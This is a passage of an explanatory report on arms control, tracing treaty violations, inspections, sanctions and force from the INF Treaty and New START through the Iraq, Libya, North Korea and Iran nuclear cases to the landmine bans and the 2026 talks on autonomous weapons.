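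Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. He said Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful to an observer who did not know that both used the same missile.

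Russia countered that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In January 2019 the Russian army displayed what it said was the 9M729 and its canister, but American officials stayed away because a static display could not show the missile's range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Washington had seen the breach, but it spent five years on diplomacy and modest sanctions that did not change Russia's mind. This was Iklé's problem of what happens after detection. Washington also had little left to bargain with. In the 1980s, American missiles in West Germany could strike the Soviet Union within minutes, and the treaty removed them. By 2014, Russia faced no such missiles, while China and other countries near its borders were building the types it had renounced. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have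 felt the treaty no longer gave it a fair balance, and that cheating can be a sign of a problem both parties should address. That explains why Russia was tempted to cheat, but not why it disguised the breach instead of using the treaty's withdrawal clause, except that the disguise kept the Americans bound for longer.

### New START and the limits that remain in 2026

New START capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550, and both countries met that limit by 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. President Vladimir Putin said he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat, but promised to respect the treaty's caps. The United States withheld its own data in return. American officials could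 no longer confirm the Russian numbers precisely, though they saw no sign of a large build-up above the limit.

Putin ended the transparency measures but, as far as anyone could see, stayed under the warhead cap. Exceeding it would have cost money and given the United States a reason to load more warheads onto its own missiles, which it could have done quickly.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*, an Associated Press report, says that Putin had offered the previous September to observe the treaty's caps for another year if Washington did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was violating, and wanted a new one that included China, which had refused to join.

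On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning, Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to its own build-up, and that this would be hard for him. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before any talks.

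Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and quotes Putin as saying that the declaration would not force any country to comply. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to speak of formal talks with Washington, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

No agreement now caps the American or Russian arsenal. The remaining arrangements are Cold War measures for avoiding accidents, such as advance notice of missile launches and round-the-clock communication centres. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might join some of these. It also raises the possibility of a voluntary three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could easily accept this limit because it is unlikely to reach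 that number, but for the same reason the limit would restrain it very little.

### Which breaches changed the balance

Sceptics have long argued that Moscow exploited these treaties. In the late 1970s, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that a series of small violations could add up to a shift in military power. Perkovich, who favours arms control, partly agrees. He thinks states without free media or opposition parties may find cheating less risky than democracies do.

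SALT I allowed the military shift that most alarmed American planners in those years. The agreement let the Soviet Union keep silos in which it then replaced older missiles with the larger SS-19, which carried six warheads. By the end of the decade, American officials feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most of theirs on the ground. The United States had objected to heavier missiles during the talks but had failed to get a precise limit into the text. Sceptics can fairly say that Moscow used every gap in the agreement, but so did Washington, which had been the first to put multiple warheads on its missiles.

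Defenders of the treaties reply that the breaches were detected and limited. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet violations did not bring down the ABM Treaty or prevent the INF Treaty and START I, and that the Soviet Union eventually addressed the violations. Perkovich compares the peak stockpiles of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads with roughly 4,000 on each side in recent years. That comparison overstates the treaties' effect, because the Cold War ended in between and both countries scrapped thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

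The Krasnoyarsk radar never worked, so it changed nothing. By encrypting test signals, the Soviet Union kept information from the Americans but gained no new weapon. The United States considered the SS-25 one new missile type too many under SALT II. The missile carried a single warhead and was hard to find, so it made Soviet forces more likely to survive an attack without making them much better at launching one.

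The 9M729 missile is the treaty violation most likely to have mattered. It gave Russia a mobile weapon that could strike deep into Europe, and Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia was firing it at his country. But Russian ships and aircraft already carried cruise missiles with similar reach, which the treaty had never covered. The 9M729 gave Russia a real advantage in the region but did not threaten America's ability to retaliate.

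Withdrawals from the treaties changed more than cheating did. Perkovich observes that Moscow has tended to cheat on agreements and Washington to leave them, as it left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying. After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States could build the missiles the treaty had banned, and in 2024 it sent launchers for them to the Philippines, within range of China. A government that leaves openly at least warns its rivals, but both treaties required only six months' notice, while Japan had to give two years' notice before it could leave the Washington naval treaty.

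## Attempts to keep Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran from nuclear weapons

The American-Soviet treaties bound two governments that could each respond to a breach by building more weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, places unequal obligations on its members. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs, and every other member promises never to acquire one. In exchange, the other members may use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

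Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and they built nuclear weapons. Most members have never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is little evidence that the treaty restrains countries that do. Iraq, Libya and North Korea secretly worked towards one while they were members, and Western officials suspect that Iran did so until 2003.

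### What inspectors may see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without weapons keep their promise. Each government declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras so that they would notice if any material went missing.

They have to notice quickly, because the same machines have civilian and military uses. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material if its owners keep enriching.

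The original system mainly covered what a government had declared. In 1997, after Iraq exploited this, the agency introduced an optional Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It had already tightened the rule on new plants. Governments once had to describe a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but the modified rule requires design information as soon as they decide to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

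The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone. If its 35-nation board finds a breach, it must report the member to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

### Iraq disarmed but could not prove it

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some on the same site, and came close to building a weapon before the Gulf War.

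After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Saddam Hussein to give up his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept sanctions on Iraq until he did. Inspectors had far wider powers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them, and they demolished the enrichment plants. Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons itself and kept poor records, which later made its claims hard to check. It also kept hiding parts of its programmes. Inspectors learned the full extent of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family dispute.

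The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that the other programmes had stopped by 1996. He had disarmed while defying the inspectors who were supposed to confirm it. The group also concluded that he planned to resume weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and Iraq still had the experts it would need.

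Coe and Vaynman explain this by Saddam's fear of being overthrown. During the 1990s, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to remove him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved a palace or a site belonging to that office.

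A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. He told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about Washington's reaction. Coe and Vaynman think investigators gave this motive too much weight, and the locations of the inspections Iraq obstructed support their view. But Saddam could have had both motives, and either would mean he feared what his enemies would learn from an honest inspection.

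American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as proof of guilt. Their intelligence agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, but they based this almost entirely on presumption. They did not expect to find direct evidence because they thought Iraq was so good at hiding things.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam, he would have accepted them and there would have been no war. Events in the last months before the invasion cast doubt on whether accepting inspections would have prevented it. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered a presidential palace within weeks. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Questions about chemical and biological weapons remained open, but the United States could have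 waited for answers if that was all it wanted. It invaded within two weeks. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so it is unclear whether any degree of access would have prevented the invasion.

### What Gaddafi gave up and what he received

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Inspectors did not discover the purchases, but in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's representatives approached British intelligence and offered to discuss his weapons. That October, American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi publicly renounced the programme in December, and American aircraft soon flew its most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

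Gaddafi had been trying to escape isolation for years before he gave up his nuclear program. Sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, had damaged his oil industry. In 1999 he surrendered two suspects, and his envoys secretly offered American officials his chemical weapons. His nuclear program was also not working. Libya had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and was years from a bomb. American officials credited his decision to the example of Iraq, and fear probably affected the timing.

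For several years, both sides largely kept their promises. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But Gaddafi held back some chemical shells, which his successors declared after his fall.

In 2011, Gaddafi's forces threatened to crush an uprising in Benghazi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft then helped the rebels win. The rebels killed Gaddafi that October. No one had formally guaranteed that he could stay in power whatever he did to his own people, but other governments concluded that giving up his weapons programme had left him vulnerable. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment.

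Gaddafi might have fallen anyway, since a half-built enrichment programme would not have deterred NATO in 2011. A finished weapon might have.

### North Korea keeps its bomb

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium, the other bomb material, than it had declared. When the inspectors asked to see two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

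President Bill Clinton considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul. In October 1994, the United States and North Korea made a deal instead. North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, with its allies, two reactors less suited to making bombs.

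The freeze held for eight years and kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, with enough plutonium for five or six weapons, under inspection. But American fuel oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying enrichment technology from Khan's network, which gave it a second route to the bomb that the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see.

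In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment programme, and the fuel shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. It gave one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. That April, its foreign ministry said the war in Iraq showed that disarming through inspection invites attack.

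North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has tested six. Later talks brought inspectors back for a time, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Kim Jong Un's negotiations with President Donald Trump collapsed in 2019, after Kim offered to close facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from the main sanctions.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors the country by satellite, and in November 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, reported a new extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. North Korea built the extension's exterior in about six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). North Korea's foreign minister calls nuclear weapons the "strongest guarantee" of the country's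 sovereignty (Al Momento's *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear* (2026)), and Kim Jong Un's sister calls its nuclear status "absolute" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)).

The artillery aimed at Seoul had already helped deter an American attack in 1994, so nuclear weapons are not the only reason nobody has invaded North Korea. But if Kim gave them up now, he would be trading weapons he has for promises.

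### The 2015 limits on Iran

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had hidden from inspectors. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) reports that sanctions shrank Iran's economy by 20% between 2011 and 2015. In 2013, Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted.

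In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The table compares the agreement's main limits with Iran's position just before the first strikes, which came seven years after the United States withdrew.

| | 2015 limit | Duration | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg | 15 years | 9,875 kg |
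| Centrifuges | About 6,100 | 10 years | Nearly 22,000 |

Uranium gets easier to enrich as it approaches bomb grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 heavier atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and most of the work goes into removing the first of these heavier atoms. The standard formula for enrichment work, assuming a typical share of uranium-235 is left in the waste, shows that uranium at 3.67% has already received nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade (90%), and uranium at 60% about 98%. The cap on the enrichment level therefore mattered as much as the cap on the amount. American officials estimated that the limits together lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

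Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol and had to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 days. In return it received nearly $100 billion in sanctions relief. The negotiators also made sure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote.

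Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The exceptions were small, such as two brief periods when Iran held too much heavy water, which is used in some reactors. Critics objected mainly that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported abroad, and that its main limits would expire. Trump, who shared these objections, withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, hoping for a broader agreement.

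### Enrichment after the American exit

The new sanctions caused Iran's worst economic crisis in forty years and cut its oil exports by more than half. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in steps. It dropped the remaining limits after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani in January 2020.

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified rule on new plants. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, so they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had. That April, someone sabotaged the enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%.

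By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. American intelligence agencies judged that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. But Iran had stopped cooperating properly with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, and on 12 June the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations.

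### The strikes and the war

Israel attacked the next day, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating. On 22 June, American aircraft struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The IAEA judged that the attacks had set the programme back by only months. The institute's estimate covers only those plants, and Iran could combine surviving uranium with centrifuges installed elsewhere.

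Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister then signed an agreement in Cairo, and inspectors returned under it to many of the undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement in November, when the IAEA's board pressed it to account for the uranium.

On 26 February 2026, American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. The Omani mediator spoke of significant progress and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Iran still refused to give up enrichment. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases and energy sites in the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route.

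Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, describes a June memorandum that was supposed to end the war. In it, Iran again promised never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to resolve what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions as part of a final deal, which the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate. Fighting over shipping in the strait broke the ceasefire within two weeks, and the deadline passed in August without a deal, as Yang (2026) reports in *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, US, Iran further apart*.

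### What inspectors can see in late 2026

Since the war began, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. They cannot say where the 440.9 kg is, how much of it survives or whether Iran is enriching uranium anywhere. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored much of the material. European and other Western officials say intelligence reports place a significant part of it under a mountain near Natanz, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

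Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that nobody from the agency has seen, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. Iran disclosed the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. If Iran had still been following the modified rule, it would have given the agency the plans when it decided to build.

In September 2026, the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It had held off in 2025 to give Iran time to change course (UK government, 2026). Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any penalty (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

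Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, which it said could draw inspectors into spying. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action followed findings by the agency in 2025 and 2026.

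These complaints suit a government that wants to hide uranium, but the danger they describe is real, because inspectors who find the stockpile could expose it to attack. As with Saddam, Iran's refusal alone does not show whether it is building a bomb. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) adds that without inspectors, negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

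Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal with Iran, although his vice-president had recently proposed direct talks (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Five days later, American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on the island of Qeshm (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

### What each tool achieved

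Inspection was the cheapest tool and gave the best information where governments allowed it. Inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003 and about Iran's compliance after 2015. They missed secret work in Iraq before 1991 and in Libya, and they could not force any government to stop the work they did find. Intelligence services used inspection in Iraq as cover for spying, which gave later governments a reason to refuse inspectors.

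Sanctions pushed Gaddafi and Iran to negotiate. In Iraq, they denied Saddam money and equipment but also subjected ordinary Iraqis to a decade of poverty. Sanctions by themselves did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran went from fewer than 200 installed centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013 as sanctions increased, and it accepted limits only when the United States offered sanctions relief and dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching entirely. The sanctions after 2018 did great damage to Iran's economy, but the United States had tied them to demands Iran would not meet, and Iran enriched more.

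The longest periods of verified restraint in North Korea and Iran came in response to inducements. The eight-year freeze in North Korea cost the United States a few hundred million dollars, far less than a war. But the freeze covered only plutonium and left the reactor intact, so North Korea could restart it.

Sabotage, which some strategists now propose using against rival AI projects, did little to delay Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Another act of sabotage in 2021 may have been counterproductive, because Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%.

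Force has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam responded by building a larger programme in secret. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq removed a leader who meant to rearm, but Iraq had no active nuclear programme by then, and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

The strikes on Iran destroyed more equipment than any sabotage had, and Iran has not tested a bomb. By September, a human rights group had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran from the 2026 war, and the true number is probably higher. The strikes also ended the monitoring that had accounted for nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. A senior European official quoted in Khaleej Times said the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". That may be wrong if the uranium is buried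 where Iran can't reach it, but nobody outside Iran can check.

### Whether a leader can believe the promise

A threat changes a selfish leader's behaviour only if he believes that giving in will end the punishment. Saddam had reason to doubt this, because in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed. Iran kept to its nuclear limits and lost the sanctions relief anyway. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

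Iraq and North Korea had secret nuclear programmes before Washington promised them anything, and Iran was hiding sites long before the 2015 agreement, so broken promises do not explain why these governments wanted nuclear weapons. North Korea had already tested twice when Gaddafi died, and Iran signed its agreement four years later, so his death did not make bargains impossible. There is stronger evidence that, after a broken promise or a death like Gaddafi's, leaders ask for a benefit they can collect at once and a way to retaliate if it stops.

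The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return automatically if Iran cheated, but it gave Iran no similar remedy if the United States left. Iran could do little except enrich uranium again, which it did. Under American law the deal was not a treaty, so a new president could abandon it without asking Congress.

The 2026 dispute over Iran's uranium involves the same problem. Davenport reports that Trump still appears to want the diluted material shipped abroad, while Iran wants to keep it. Keeping it would let Iran's leaders resume their nuclear program more easily if the United States withdrew from a deal again, which is also why the United States wants it removed.

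The June memorandum shows that leaders who distrust each other this much may still sign an agreement. Iran received a licence to sell oil almost immediately and left the hardest nuclear questions for later. American critics in both parties called the terms a win for Iran. By November, Iran was demanding that Washington act first, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling allies that economic pressure would continue until Iran made concessions.

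## Landmines, cluster munitions and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powerful states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. More than a hundred states gave up landmines and cluster munitions under the treaties banning them, but the United States, Russia and China did not join and kept theirs. Campaigners now want a treaty on autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel landmine is already a crude autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it, with no further action by whoever laid it.

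### How two treaties escaped the veto

The main forum for limiting such weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which has 128 members. Members add protocols on particular weapons to the convention, and they decide by consensus, as in the talks on biological weapons. In 1996, they tightened the protocol on mines but could not agree on a ban.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which had not yet been drafted. Interested governments negotiated the text outside the CCW, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in South Korea and a delay before the main obligations applied. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's consensus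 rule, it could have blocked any text that did not include both.

The Ottawa Convention took effect in 1999. Members may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten, with possible extensions, to clear their minefields. They report on their progress each year, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission to a member accused of cheating. More than 160 states have belonged to the convention, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined.

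Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill people as mines do. In 2007, after CCW talks on them had stalled, a coalition of states began the Oslo Process. Wan and colleagues point out that, unlike in the CCW, participants accepted the goal before they began, gave themselves two years, could vote, and worked with civil society groups in the room. They agreed on a treaty banning the weapons in 2008, and about 110 states now belong to it.

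### What the bans changed

Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed about 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million bomblets. Armies might have scrapped many of these weapons anyway, because they were old. Finland is a better test of the Ottawa Convention's effect. It put off joining until 2012 because its army relied on mines to defend a long border with Russia, and then it destroyed about a million of them.

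The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, fewer than 4,000 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Much of the fall between 1999 and 2013 came from clearance work and the end of several wars, and new wars caused much of the rise since then. Armed groups that belong to no treaty also lay many home-made mines.

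The bans had some influence on states that never joined. In the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016 and blamed falling orders and the political climate. But the United States was not fighting the kind of defensive land war in which mines are most useful. When Ukraine was fighting such a war, the United States sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

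Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions on a large scale in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used cluster munitions too. Wan and colleagues argue that, because of the cluster munitions treaty, using these weapons now damages a user's reputation in a way it did not before. President Putin was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion, so a little more condemnation probably didn't matter much to him. Stigma has more effect on governments that value their reputation and have another weapon they can use instead.

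### The withdrawals along Russia's border

In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces should be free to use any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern flank. In April, Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw. Its government saw no immediate threat of attack but expected Russia to remain dangerous for a long time.

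All five gave the required six months' notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, which the other four had never joined.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. It had already accepted the American mines, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention. The text does not allow suspension, and several members objected. The drafters had written the rule on wartime withdrawal for this situation, but it did not restrain a government fighting for its survival.

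Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, so its neighbours could not make it give up mines by giving up their own. They could also leave without freeing Russia from any limit, whereas a party that left one of the American-Soviet missile treaties would have freed its rival. Members of the Ottawa Convention complied out of conviction, to protect their reputation, or because they had little need of mines. The last reason stopped applying to the states on Russia's border when Russia invaded Ukraine.

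Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so it gives up less by forgoing mines, and its government argued that withdrawals weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. An unrestrained neighbour therefore does not force every state to abandon a ban, although five of the six NATO members bordering Russia did abandon this one.

Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) treats the withdrawals as a sign that rules are fragile when armies consider a weapon useful and have already built it into their plans. Finland's case supports this argument only partly, because Finland wanted mines back even after destroying its own and planning its defence without them for a decade.

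### Why governments agreed to ban blinding lasers

CCW members have banned one weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995, they agreed on a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It bans using or transferring these lasers but lets armies use others to measure distance and guide weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* calls this a major exception, since governments have usually banned weapons only after seeing the harm they did in war.

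The ban on blinding laser weapons affected existing programmes. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted one the month governments adopted the protocol. China, Russia and the United States later joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons on any scale.

The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, so states must have had other reasons to hold back. Armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Without the ban, their own soldiers would have faced the same weapon. The drafters could also define the weapon narrowly, by what it was designed to do.

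The Lieber Institute proposes to follow this example by banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and restricting other kinds of autonomy. The proposal is similarly narrow, but armies would give up much more. A drone that can finish an attack by itself still works when the enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. This matters a great deal in Ukraine, where both sides jam constantly.

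### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A treaty proposal needed approval by consensus, first from the group and then from the full membership. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that repeatedly blocked negotiations.

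The group moved slowly, as its successive instructions show. In 2021, members asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots). From 2023, it had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (quoted in United Nations, 2025).

The experts agreed on those elements in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the text at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and requires enough human judgement and control to comply with the law of armed conflict. It also includes measures on reducing risk and on who is responsible when something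 goes wrong.

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others weakened the text at the end. The final version does not refer to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to in den Bosch. The loss of traceability was more serious, because traceability means being able to establish afterwards who or what decided to attack.

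At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could make attacks more lawful. He accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. Such a rule would be nearly impossible to break, because each state would decide for itself what counted as compliance.

### The conference of November 2026

A review conference of all CCW members in Geneva was to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. The United States wanted five years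 of talks on a non-binding instrument.

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on whether negotiations should begin. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the Assembly could only make recommendations to the CCW. It was the fourth such resolution in four years.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
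| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal talks in New York |
| Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements of an instrument |
| Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations on an instrument |

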